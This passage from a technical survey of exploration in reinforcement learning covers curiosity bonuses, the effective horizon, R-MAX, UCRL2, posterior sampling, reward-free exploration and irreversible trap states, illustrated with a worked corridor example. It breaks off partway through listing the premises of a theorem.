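An obvious remedy is to reward the learner for finding something new. A common version, often called curiosity, adds a bonus equal to the learner's error in predicting what it will observe next. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the far end. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, did not find the goal in any trial when trained on that reward alone. With the curiosity bonus, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

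They then added a television to the maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if the run was long enough. Because the channel is random, even a perfect model's average prediction error stays as high as the randomness of the outcome, so the bonus never disappears.

The noisy TV is an uninformative state when measured by information gain, even though the learner's prediction error stays high. Suppose the TV has two equally likely channels and the learner has already watched it 100 times. The average surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to what it saw) is still 0.69 per view, but the predicted information gain is about 0.00005.

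*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this problem and an early remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. The remedy is to reward prediction errors only when they shrink over time. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops a method that also rewards learning progress, but still describes robust exploration near such noise as an open problem. Counting visits to each state also avoids the noise in small grid worlds, but it isn't feasible when the learner rarely sees the same state twice.

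It is less clear how often the problem comes up outside experiments designed to produce it. Burda and colleagues didn't observe it in their experiments on games, where one of their curious agents collected more game reward than a random agent in 75 per cent of the Atari titles without receiving that reward in training. The problem also doesn't affect learners without a novelty bonus. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carries the television through a maze and can watch it at any time. Plain PPO scored 0.85 there, better than every curiosity method except the one that the paper proposes, which scored 0.9. Similarly, if every cell of the corridor had a third action, Watch, that left the learner where it was, a purely random learner would still collect the 10, but it would need 93 steps instead of 62.

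### States that restrict later learning

A learner that measures information gain correctly can still run out of things to learn too early, because it may enter a state from which it can't get back. Loxley calls these restrictive states. They include absorbing states, which the learner can never leave, and non-backtracking states, which work like one-way doors.

In one of Loxley's examples, the learner passes through four states in order, with no way back, and has four actions in each. It has 40 steps to estimate the transition probabilities. The best plan spreads the repeatable observations fairly evenly, with 7, 9, 9 and 12 in the four states. A greedy explorer, which always takes the action with the highest predicted gain, gets 3, 3, 3 and 28 at best, and choosing at random is no better. The greedy explorer predicts the same gain from an untried action that leads onwards as from any other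 untried action, so it soon moves on and can't return to the earlier states.

The remedy is to delay irreversible actions until the learner has explored what comes before them. In a grid of 16 squares with an absorbing corner, Loxley's policy stays out of the corner until step 186 of 200. However, the method finds the right delays by running many simulated trajectories, which a learner with one unbroken stream of experience can't do. It also assumes that the learner knows roughly how many restrictive states there are.

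### Why random exploration often works anyway

The most common algorithms in modern reinforcement learning explore more or less at random, yet they often succeed. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, set out to explain why. They assembled BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic MDPs from popular benchmarks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels of the Procgen games and 33 on small grid worlds. They enumerated all the states of each MDP, up to tens of millions, to compute exact Q-values.

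They found that in about two thirds of these MDPs an agent can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value under the *random* policy. In other words, the best action is the one that works out best if the agent behaves at random afterwards. This property also goes with success in practice:

| Greedy on the random policy's Q-values | PPO finds an optimal policy within 5 million steps | PPO does not |
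|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO therefore succeeded in 77 per cent of the MDPs with the property and 29 per cent of those without it.

Laidlaw and colleagues generalise the property using a simple algorithm. In the current state, the algorithm tries every sequence of $k$ actions, follows each with random actions until the episode ends, and repeats this $m$ times per sequence. It then commits to the first action of the sequence with the best average reward and moves on to the next step. With $A$ actions and episodes of $T$ steps, this takes $T^2A^k m$ steps in total. The effective horizon $H$ is the exponent in this cost when $k$ and $m$ are as good as they can be:

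$$T^2A^k m = T^2A^{H}, \qquad H = \min_k \left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

where $m_k$ is the number of repeats needed for an even chance of finding an optimal policy. This has nothing to do with the other effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, except the name. The worst case for learning grows like $A^T$, so random exploration is affordable when $H$ is much smaller than $T$. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, $H$ is at most 10.2. The worst-case figure for that game is about $10^{25}$ steps, but PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million.

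Across BRIDGE, the effective-horizon bound had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound. Using the results of DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) to predict those of PPO gives a similar correlation, 0.77.

$H$ can be small even when the reward comes after a long delay, as long as random behaviour still earns clearly more reward after a good action than after a bad one. If every correct action adds a point and the game awards all the points at the end, random continuations reveal the value of a good first action quite quickly. If only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, the difference is tiny and $H$ is about as large as $T$. The corridor fails in another way, because the random policy's Q-values are higher for Return in cells 1 and 2. Acting greedily on these values becomes optimal only after four rounds of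 value iteration, which corresponds to trying all 32 sequences of five actions.

BRIDGE is good evidence about popular benchmarks, but it probably overstates how well random exploration works in general, because researchers are more likely to adopt a benchmark on which existing algorithms make some progress. Episodes in BRIDGE also last at most 200 steps, which limits the harm a long horizon can do.

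The results extend beyond deterministic problems. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, made the same MDPs random by giving each step a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of them, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values still achieved at least 95 per cent of the best possible return. They also built a learning algorithm that gathers its data through random exploration, which succeeded in 85 per cent of the environments where both PPO and DQN did, and in none where both failed.

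*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye et al., 2025) shows that the property must hold in deterministic, tree-shaped MDPs, where each state has only one predecessor and the only reward is a fixed amount for a correct final outcome. Under the random policy, an action's Q-value is then proportional to the probability of reaching a correct outcome after taking it. The Q-value is positive exactly when a correct outcome is still possible, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value never makes a correct outcome unreachable.

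The theorem concerns exact Q-values, though, and doesn't make them faster to learn. In a tree with two actions at each of 20 steps and one correct outcome, a random learner succeeds about once in a million episodes, and all its estimates are zero until the first success. He and colleagues apply the idea to language models that already have some skill at mathematics, which makes the first success much easier to find.

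### When getting stuck is certain, likely or avoidable

In the long run, a learner that always chooses uniformly at random in the corridor spends half of its steps in cell 1, a quarter in cell 2, an eighth in cell 3 and a sixteenth in each of the last two cells. These shares don't change however long it runs. The learner is slow to find the reward but doesn't get slower over time, so "drift" is the wrong word for its behaviour.

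If the pit from the earlier example is added, and the learner can reach it from cell 3 through a third action, Jump, a random learner without resets is certain to end up there. In 80 per cent of cases, it does so before collecting its first reward of 10. With the strong preference for Return and 10 per cent randomness, the learner collects the 10 before entering the pit only once in 401 attempts. A learner that never stops trying every action provably ends up in a state with no exit whenever that state can be reached from every other state.

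Exponential waiting times aren't always caused by random exploration. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any learning algorithm there is a deterministic MDP that takes about $TA^T/2$ steps to solve. It works like a combination lock that gives no hint until the whole combination is right. But random exploration can also take exponentially long on problems with few states, such as the long corridor, where a more systematic learner would be much faster.

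Learners that act on what they have learned so far tend to get stuck when there is a modest reward nearby and a better one behind several steps that look worse. Some learners counter this tendency by giving untried actions optimistic estimates or by rewarding randomness in the policy.

This difficulty disappears if the learner has a simulator for a small MDP, and it largely disappears if episodes can begin anywhere. Suppose each episode in the corridor starts in a randomly chosen cell. Even the learner that prefers Return and acts at random only 10 per cent of the time then has a 1 in 5 chance of starting in cell 5 and a 1 in 20 chance of advancing from there. It will collect its first reward of 10 within about 100 episodes on average, instead of after 3.4 million steps.

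## Directed exploration and what it costs

A learner can cross the corridor much faster than it would by chance if it keeps track of what it has not tried and seeks it out. In most methods with guarantees, the learner either assumes that anything untried is as good as it could be, or draws a random guess at the whole MDP and acts on it for a while.

### R-MAX and optimism

Researchers had long used optimism about untested actions as a rule of thumb. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, turned it into a simple algorithm with a proof:

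1. Imagine an MDP in which every action in every state pays the maximum reward, $R_{\max}$, and leads to an extra state that pays $R_{\max}$ forever.
2. Compute the best policy for this imagined MDP and follow it.
3. Record what each state-action pair does. After enough tries of a pair, mark it as known and replace its imagined outcome with the observed one.
4. Plan again and go back to step 2.

Brafman and Tennenholtz score policies by average reward, but the method also works with discounting. In the corridor, $R_{\max}$ is 10, so the method values an untested pair at 100. One try makes a pair known because the corridor is deterministic.

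Suppose the learner tries Return first whenever two actions look equally good. In cell 1 it tests Return and then Advance, which takes two steps. In cell 2 it tests Return, which sends it back to cell 1, so it has to walk to cell 2 again before it can test Advance. Cell $s$ takes $s+1$ steps, so the whole corridor takes $2+3+4+5+6 = 20$ steps. The learner collects its first reward of 10 on the last step.

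With 20 cells and a discount factor of, say, 0.99, the same procedure takes 230 steps, while a purely random learner needs 2.1 million on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, the learner using this procedure gives up after testing Return in cell 17. This is the right choice, because the reward at the end is then too far away to justify going there.

A learner that tries Advance first collects the 10 on its fifth step. Both actions in cell 5 then seem to be worth 100, and the learner may stay there without ever testing Return, which is harmless because staying is optimal. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove more generally that, over the next $T$ steps, the learner either earns an average reward within $\alpha$ of the best possible or has a chance of at least $\alpha/R_{\max}$ of trying an unknown pair.

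The proof starts from the fact that the best policy for the imagined MDP earns at least as much there as any policy earns in the real one. The two MDPs differ only on paths that reach an unknown pair. If the learner seldom reaches one, its real reward is close to its imagined reward, and therefore close to optimal. If it often reaches one, it soon runs out of unknown pairs.

The learner's value for $R_{\max}$ must not be too low. If it is set to 3, the learner estimates that an untested pair is worth 30. It reaches cell 5, tests Return, and goes back to cell 1. It now estimates that going back to test Advance is worth $0.9^4 \times 30 = 19.7$, which is less than the 20 it gets from choosing Return forever. It therefore stops exploring and never tries Advance in cell 5, which would give the reward of 10.

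When outcomes are random, the learner must try a pair many times before it can call the pair known. With $N$ states and a tolerated error of $\varepsilon$, the proof uses about $(4NTR_{\max}/\varepsilon)^3$ tries, where $T$ is the number of steps that an optimal policy needs to get its average reward within $\varepsilon$ of its long-run level. For the corridor with $\varepsilon = 1$, $T$ is 40 and the formula gives 512 billion tries per pair. The proof was meant to show that the guarantee is polynomial in all these quantities, but the threshold it uses is too large to be practical.

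The guarantee also depends on the learner being able to return to states it has left. Brafman and Tennenholtz compare the learner's reward with what a policy can secure from the worst starting state. They argue that nothing stronger is reasonable, since a learner can find the best action in a state only if it can visit that state many times. In the corridor with a pit, the worst starting state is the pit, where every policy earns nothing, so any behaviour meets the guarantee.

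### UCRL2 and the diameter

R-MAX treats a pair as either completely unknown or completely known. UCRL2, an algorithm from Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, lets its optimism shrink gradually as the data come in. It works in phases, without any resets between them:

1. At the start of a phase, compute the average reward and the observed transition frequencies for each pair.
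2. Form a confidence set of all the MDPs that are compatible with these figures.
3. Find the MDP in this set with the highest achievable average reward, and a policy that achieves it (nearly).
4. Follow this policy until the number of tries of some pair has doubled since the phase began, then start a new phase.

For a pair that the learner has tried $n$ times by step $t$, the set contains every next-state distribution $\tilde{p}$ whose distance from the observed frequencies $\hat{p}$ satisfies

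$$\sum_{s'} |\tilde{p}(s') - \hat{p}(s')| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{14\,S \log(2At/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, and $\delta$ the tolerated probability of failure. A similar interval covers the reward. Step 3 is a variant of value iteration. In each backup, the planner moves as much probability as the set allows to the next state with the highest current value, and takes it from the states with the lowest.

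Jaksch and colleagues measure regret against the best long-run average reward $\rho^*$, so that regret after $T$ steps is $T\rho^*$ minus the reward collected. How large it gets depends on how long it takes to recover from a mistake. They capture this with the diameter:

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \; \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{steps to reach } s' \text{ from } s \text{ under } \pi\right]$$

The diameter of an MDP is the average travel time between the two states that are furthest apart, when the learner takes the fastest route. The corridor's diameter is 4. If the corridor also had a pit with a 1 in 1,000 chance per step of escaping to cell 1, the diameter would be 1,004, and if the pit had no exit, the diameter would be infinite. An MDP is communicating exactly when its diameter is finite.

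With rewards between 0 and 1, Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every starting state and every $T > 1$,

$$\text{Regret}(T) \;\le\; 34\, D\, S \sqrt{A\,T \log(T/\delta)}$$

The regret depends on the diameter $D$ because two states can't differ in value by more than $D$. From the worse state, the learner can reach the better one in at most $D$ steps on average, losing at most 1 unit of reward per step. An error in the estimated transition probabilities therefore adds at most $D/2$ times its size to the regret at each step. These errors shrink like $\sqrt{S/n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the learner has tried the state-action pair. Over $T$ steps spread across $SA$ pairs, they add up to order $\sqrt{S} \times \sqrt{SAT} = S\sqrt{AT}$.

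Regret therefore grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per step goes to zero. But a learner can't lose more than 1 per step, so the bound is informative only once it falls below $T$. In the corridor, with rewards divided by 10 and $\delta = 0.05$, this takes about 18 million steps. The confidence sets are correspondingly loose. At step 1,000, the learner must have tried a pair 198 times before the set rules out any next-state distribution for it.

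For at least 10 states and 10 actions, $D \ge 20\log_A S$ and $T \ge DSA$, Jaksch and colleagues show that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ on some MDP with these parameters. This lower bound is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of about $\sqrt{DS}$, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

If the diameter is infinite, so is the upper bound. A better proof would not remove this problem, because a learner that has fallen into a trap loses the same amount at every later step, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

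If the best average reward exceeds the next best by a gap $g$, regret eventually grows only like $\log T$, and the main term of UCRL2's expected regret is at most $34^2 D^2 S^2 A \log(T)/g$. In the corridor, where $g$ is 0.8, this term is about 24 million after a billion steps, compared with 148 million from the square-root bound. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) studies the smallest possible constant in front of $\log T$ and proves that it is finite for every communicating MDP with rewards of 0 or 1. The paper also conjectures that the constant is at most of order $SAD^2/g$, a factor of $S$ below UCRL2's, but leaves the proof to future work.

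The diameter can also be too pessimistic. Suppose cell 5 had an action that led, once in a thousand tries, to a side room with no reward and a door straight back. The diameter would rise above 1,000 although nobody needs to visit the room. A better measure is the span, which is the difference between the best and the worst starting state in total long-run reward. The span stays at 4 here, and it never exceeds the diameter. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) uses the span to get what it describes as the first minimax-optimal bound for average reward that also improves when outcomes vary little. ("Minimax-optimal" means that no algorithm has a better worst case, usually up to logarithms.)

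That result covers *weakly* communicating MDPs, which may also have states that every policy eventually leaves for good. Losing access to such states does not hurt the learner in the long run. The pit is different because some policies can stay in the corridor forever, which the learner can no longer do once it falls in.

### Posterior sampling

Optimistic planning can be laborious, since the planner has to search a whole set of MDPs. Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, needs a single ordinary MDP each time:

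1. Start with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible MDPs.
2. At the beginning of each episode, draw one MDP from the current distribution.
3. Compute the best policy for that MDP and follow it for the whole episode.
4. Update the distribution with the new data (it is then called the posterior) and go back to step 2.

Suppose the learner is uncertain only about whether the reward for Advance in cell 5 is 10 or 0, and considers both equally likely. At the start of each episode it draws one of the two values at random. When it draws 10, it walks straight to the end, so it discovers the true reward in two episodes on average. This works because the learner keeps the same guess for the whole episode. If it drew a new one at every step of a long episode, it would choose between Advance and Return with equal probability, and would take as long as the random learner.

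The analysis relies on the observation in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) that, given the data so far, the sampled MDP has the same distribution as the true one. Their optimal values are therefore equal on average, so the expected regret is the expected difference between the value of the learner's policy in the sampled MDP and its value in the true one. This difference doesn't depend on the unknown optimal policy, and it shrinks as the data reduce uncertainty about the transitions.

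This argument bounds *Bayesian* regret, which is regret averaged over MDPs drawn from the prior. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) proved a bound of order $HS\sqrt{AT\log(SAT)}$, where $H$ is the length of an episode. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) improved this to $H\sqrt{SAT}$, up to logarithmic factors, for priors that treat the transitions of different state-action pairs as independent. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) claims the minimax rate for the leading term, which dominates when there are many episodes, even if the prior links all the rewards and transitions.

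An average over the prior can hide a bad case. If the prior gives the reward in cell 5 a probability of only 1 in 1,000, the learner takes 1,000 episodes on average to check it. This is sensible if the prior is right, but in the actual corridor it wastes nearly all of those episodes. According to *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (2026), nobody has proved a worst-case regret bound for plain posterior sampling. Such bounds exist only for variants that add optimism, although the plain method is competitive with optimistic ones in experiments.

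### What resets are worth

With resets, the diameter drops out. If every episode has $H$ steps and then starts afresh, a mistake can't cost more than one episode. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an optimistic algorithm which plans on an estimated model has a regret over $K$ episodes of order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{SAH^3K},\; HK\right\}$$

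up to logarithmic factors. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the transition probabilities may differ from one step of the episode to the next. A lower bound of the same form was already known, so this settles the question for tabular MDPs.

The second term, $HK$, is the most that a learner can lose in $K$ episodes, so the bound is trivial until $K$ exceeds $SAH$. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, $SAH$ is a million episodes. Earlier algorithms were known to be optimal only after about a trillion episodes, because their analyses required more samples than the model has entries, and the number of entries grows with $S^2$. The main obstacle to lowering this requirement was that an online learner computes its values and transition estimates from the same data, so their errors are correlated.

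The result implies that the learner needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. In the worst case, a learner with a simulator needs the same number of transitions, up to logarithms. So for small MDPs with resets, having to reach a state through actions instead of querying it directly doesn't change the order of the number of samples needed. This is because states that are hard to reach from the start also contribute little to the value of starting there.

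Regret in a typical MDP can be much lower than in the worst case. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also bound the regret by order $\sqrt{SAHK\,\mathrm{var}} + SAH^2$, where $\mathrm{var}$ measures how random the returns are. In a deterministic MDP the first term is zero, so total regret stays bounded however many episodes there are.

Without resets, the regret bound is trivial. One unbroken run of $T$ steps is a single episode with $H = T$ and $K = 1$, so the bound becomes the smaller of $\sqrt{SAT^3}$ and $T$. This is $T$, the most the learner could lose. Where the resets fall also affects which policy the learner is compared with. If episodes in the corridor last four steps, always returning is optimal, and the learner can have zero regret without ever finding the reward of 10.

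### Exploring before the reward is known

Designers often change a reward function several times before the learner behaves as they want. A learner that explores for one reward may have poor data for the next. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) study what is needed to collect a single dataset that works for any reward function. Their method, which needs resets, has two stages.

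The learner first explores without any reward from the designer. For each state and each step of the episode, it gives itself an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and learns policies that get there. It then collects data by repeatedly picking a policy at random from the full set and running it. Afterwards, it estimates the transition probabilities and plans for whatever reward function it receives, without collecting more data.

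Some states are so hard to reach that no policy could gather enough data on them. Jin and colleagues call a state significant at a given step if some policy reaches it then with probability at least $\delta$, and they ignore the rest. With $\delta = \varepsilon/(2SH^2)$, the ignored states can't change the value of any policy enough to matter. The number of episodes is at most a constant times

$$\frac{H^5S^2A\,\iota}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{S^4AH^7\iota^3}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \iota = \log\frac{SAH}{p\,\varepsilon}$$

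where $p$ is the probability of failure. They also give a lower bound of order $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$.

When the reward is fixed in advance, the amount of exploration needed grows in proportion to $S$ rather than $S^2$, so a learner that doesn't know the reward needs about $S$ times as much. For a single reward, the learner only has to estimate the average value of the next state, which is one number per state-action pair. To be ready for any reward, it has to estimate the whole distribution over the $S$ next states.

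A designer with a limited list of candidate rewards can avoid most of this sampling. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites an algorithm for $N$ reward functions that needs a number of samples growing with $S \log N$ instead of $S^2$. The $S^2$ growth applies when someone may choose the rewards after seeing the data.

If the designer who wanted a guard in cell 3 later corrected the table, the agent could use reward-free data to switch to the right policy without taking another step in the corridor.

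### Continuous systems without resets

A robot arm has continuous positions and speeds instead of a finite list of states, and there may be nobody to reset it. *NEORL* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2024) extends optimism to this setting. The learner knows the cost it should minimise but not the dynamics. It keeps a statistical model that predicts the next state, with an error band, for every state and action. In each phase it picks the policy and the dynamics within the band that together have the lowest average cost, follows the policy, and then updates the model. Each phase is twice as long as the last, so the learner updates the model often while it is inaccurate and less often as it improves. The first phase has a minimum length because switching quickly between policies can destabilise a system, even if each policy alone would keep it stable.

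Their regret bound is of order

$$\beta_T\sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T}$$

where $\Gamma_T$ measures how much $T$ observations can reveal about the dynamics, and $\beta_T$, the width of the error band, grows like $\sqrt{\Gamma_T}$. The bound therefore grows like $\Gamma_T\sqrt{T}$. For the dynamics to be learnable at all, they must be smooth in a precise sense, so that an observation in one place is informative about nearby places.

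The assumption of "bounded energy" replaces that of a finite diameter. It requires some measure of how far the system has strayed that tends to shrink by a fixed proportion per step, apart from a bounded increase, under every policy the learner may use. This is stricter than a finite diameter, which only requires that *some* policy leads back. Sukhija and colleagues show that if the control inputs are bounded, as in nearly all real machines, checking the condition for one policy is enough. Without bounded energy, the system could diverge during exploration, and there might be no long-run average cost to compare with.

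The bound grows more slowly than $T$ for common kinds of smoothness, but $T$ may have to be extremely large before this makes the bound useful. For one standard kind, $\Gamma_T$ grows like $(\log T)^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the total number of state and action dimensions. One of the test systems, a simulated swimmer, has $d = 33$. At a million steps, $(\log T)^{34}$ is about $10^{39}$, so the bound is too large to be useful there.

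The experimental results are more encouraging. The learner approached the optimal average cost in every environment tested, including the swimmer and a soft robotic arm, without any resets. Two methods that simply relied on their current model did worse. Both of them, and a version of posterior sampling, failed on a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Unlike the analysed algorithm, however, the tested one uses phases of fixed length, plans only a limited number of steps ahead, and mostly models the dynamics with neural networks.

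### Bonuses as a regulariser on visited states

Many practical methods skip the confidence set and add a bonus to the reward of rarely tried pairs, typically in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ tries. Zhang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021), in *MADE*, show that such bonuses are a form of regularisation. Write $d^\pi(s,a)$ for the share of its discounted time that a policy spends on each pair, $\rho_k(s,a)$ for the average share over the first $k$ policies, and $J$ for the expected reward. Their learner maximises

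$$J(d^\pi) + \tau_k \sum_{s,a} \sqrt{\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\rho_k(s,a)}}$$

where $\tau_k$ sets the weight of the second term. This term is large when the new policy goes where earlier ones seldom went. On its own, and if every distribution were achievable, it would be largest when $d^\pi$ is proportional to $1/\rho_k$.

Suppose the earlier policies in the corridor acted at random and spent half their time in cell 1 and a sixteenth in each of cells 4 and 5. The regulariser would then favour spending 35 per cent of the time in each of cells 4 and 5 and 4 per cent in cell 1. No policy can match these proportions exactly, because the agent must pass through other cells to reach cell 4, but the regulariser would still push the policy towards cells 4 and 5.

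To turn the regulariser into a bonus, the learner takes its derivative with respect to $d^\pi$. With a table, the result is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{mix}}(s,a)\; n(s,a)}}$$

where $d_{\text{mix}}$ is an average of past policies that gives more weight to recent ones. This is the usual count bonus with a correction that raises it for pairs the learner used to visit but has lately neglected. The ordinary count bonus corresponds to a regulariser that is linear in $d^\pi$, and the entropy of the visited pairs gives a bonus of $-\log d^\pi(s,a)$.

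So one kind of regularisation does address the problem of uninformative states. It pushes the policy away from its past data, whereas the KL limit in relative entropy policy search keeps the policy close to that data. It also differs from rewarding randomness in actions, since a policy can choose actions completely at random in every cell and still spend half of its time in cell 1.

The evidence is mainly experimental. On a task with two long chains and many dead ends, the corrected bonus beat the plain count bonus with three learning algorithms. In small procedurally generated mazes, it needed between a fifth and half as many samples as the best earlier method. The accompanying theorem shows that the learner nearly maximises the regularised objective if it has a good planner and a good estimate of which states its policies visit, but it does not bound regret.

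### Why tables don't scale

A system with 100 on-off sensors has about $10^{30}$ states. A learner may never see the same state twice, so every count stays at 0 or 1. For R-MAX, nearly every state-action pair would remain unknown, and the imagined MDP would assign the maximum reward to all the unknown pairs.

The lower bounds above grow with $S$ and hold for every algorithm, so a learner that assumes nothing about how states resemble each other has to gather data on each one separately. To avoid this, it needs an assumption that lets it apply what it learns in one state to others, like the smoothness of the dynamics in NEORL. Its guarantee then depends on how well that assumption holds.

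Optimistic planning also gets harder when a neural network predicts all the transitions. UCRL2 can choose the most favourable outcome for each state-action pair separately because its confidence set constrains each pair independently. With a neural network, changing the parameters to make one outcome more favourable changes the others as well, so the planner has to search over whole networks. Sukhija and colleagues avoid this search in practice by letting the planner choose where in the error band each next state falls, as if this were an extra action, so their method is only as reliable as the error band.

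According to Zhang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, how to compute confidence bounds efficiently for such nonlinear models is an open problem. Practical methods use substitutes such as approximate counts, prediction errors or the disagreement between several networks. These work well in some domains but usually lack guarantees, and a learner that uses them can lose track of a promising region after the exploration bonus there has faded.

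## Dangerous states and the argument that full exploration ends in them

The guarantees of R-MAX and UCRL2 are of little use in an MDP with a trap, because both methods rely on trying every action and a single try can leave the agent permanently trapped.

### Traps and costly mistakes

A trap is a set of states that has no exit and gives poor reward compared with what the agent could have had elsewhere. In the corridor, where the agent could have been collecting 10 at every step, a locked room is a trap if it gives a reward of 2 per step, but not if it gives 10.

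An agent can lose a lot of reward in a state that is not a trap. If the pit allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of escape at each step, an agent that has settled in cell 5 and then falls in loses about 10,000 in reward on average, which is 0.1 per cent of what it would collect in a million steps. If the pit has no exit, the agent loses 10 at every later step.

Discounting hides most of this difference. With a discount factor of 0.9, the pit with the rare exit is worth 0.59 and the pit without one is worth 0, while cell 1 is worth 65.61, so an agent that maximises discounted reward will avoid both pits about equally. The difference appears in average reward and regret.

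### The corridor with a fatal action

Suppose now that the agent can Jump from every cell, not only from cell 3, into the pit with no exit. An agent with the table never chooses Jump, because Jump is worth 0 everywhere, while even Return is worth 61.05.

A learner that chooses uniformly at random, without resets, jumps after three steps on average. Let $x$ be its chance of collecting the 10 first, starting from cell 1. It can advance five times in a row, or it can advance up to four times and then return, which puts it back where it started:

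$$x = \frac{1}{3^5} + x\left(\frac13 + \frac19 + \frac1{27} + \frac1{81} + \frac1{243}\right) = \frac{1 + 121x}{243}, \qquad x = \frac{1}{122}$$

A strong preference for Return makes this worse. A learner that acts at random 10 per cent of the time survives for 30 steps on average, but collects the 10 before jumping only about once in 838,000 attempts.

Optimism doesn't help either. R-MAX values every untested action at 100, including Jump. Suppose the learner breaks ties in favour of Return, then Advance, then Jump. It tests Return and Advance in cell 1 and Return in cell 2, which brings it back to cell 1. Jump is now the only action there still valued at 100, so the learner jumps on its fourth step. In the corridor without a pit, the same learner found the reward of 10 on step 20.

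A learner that breaks ties in favour of Advance survives only by luck. It settles in cell 5 because the reward there equals $R_{\max}$, the learner's upper bound on reward. If that bound were 11, the learner would keep testing and jump on its eighth step.

### Heaven or Hell

Choosing actions more cleverly does not remove the problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which.

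Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0, and consider two versions of this MDP with the actions swapped. The learner has no data on its first step, so it chooses the first action with the same probability $q$ in both versions. It ends up in Hell with probability $q$ in one version and $1-q$ in the other. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, and in that version the expected regret over $T$ steps is at least $T/2$. No learner can therefore guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that traps rule out such a guarantee even for a finite class of environments, and this example uses only two. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* makes the same point about multi-chain MDPs, the general class in which some states may be unreachable from others.

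Refusing to try anything that could be irreversible doesn't guarantee low regret. A learner that never jumps is safe in the corridor with the pit. But in another corridor, Jump might lead to a room that gives a reward of 20 at every step, and there the same learner would get at least 10 less per step than the optimal policy, forever.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) proves both halves of this dilemma for a bandit problem. In each round the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy that works well on familiar inputs. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, and the possible loss grows with the distance between the input and familiar ones. If this distance has an infinite average, then for some reward function any learner that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. One such function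 is $1 - L\|x\|$, where $\|x\|$ is the distance and $L$ a positive constant, because the expected loss in the first round is then at least $L\,\mathbb{E}\|x\| - 1$, which is infinite.

The other half concerns a learner that is too careful. Suppose every input lies at distance $T$, and committing either always gives a reward of 1 or always gives $1 - LT$, with equal probability. A learner that ever commits has an expected regret of at least $(LT-1)/2$, and one that never commits has $T/2$. Expected regret therefore grows at least linearly with $T$ in both cases.

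Positive results therefore need an extra assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort the usual assumptions into three groups: that every error is recoverable, that the learner knows enough in advance to avoid disaster, or that it can ask for help.

### A weaker goal and a stronger result

Perhaps low regret is too much to ask, since it compares the learner with a policy that never made the mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, start from a much weaker goal. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

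$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \;\to\; 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are scaled so that a value of 1 means the maximum reward at every future step. An environment is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities to any accuracy. The environment need not be a finite-state MDP, and it never restarts.

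The comparison is with the best policy *from where the agent is now*. An agent at the bottom of the pit therefore counts as optimal, because nobody could do better from there. One would expect such a lenient goal to be compatible with staying alive, but under two further premises it is not. The theorem has three premises in all:

1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.
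2. "No Heaven": in the true environment, no sequence of actions has a value that approaches 1.
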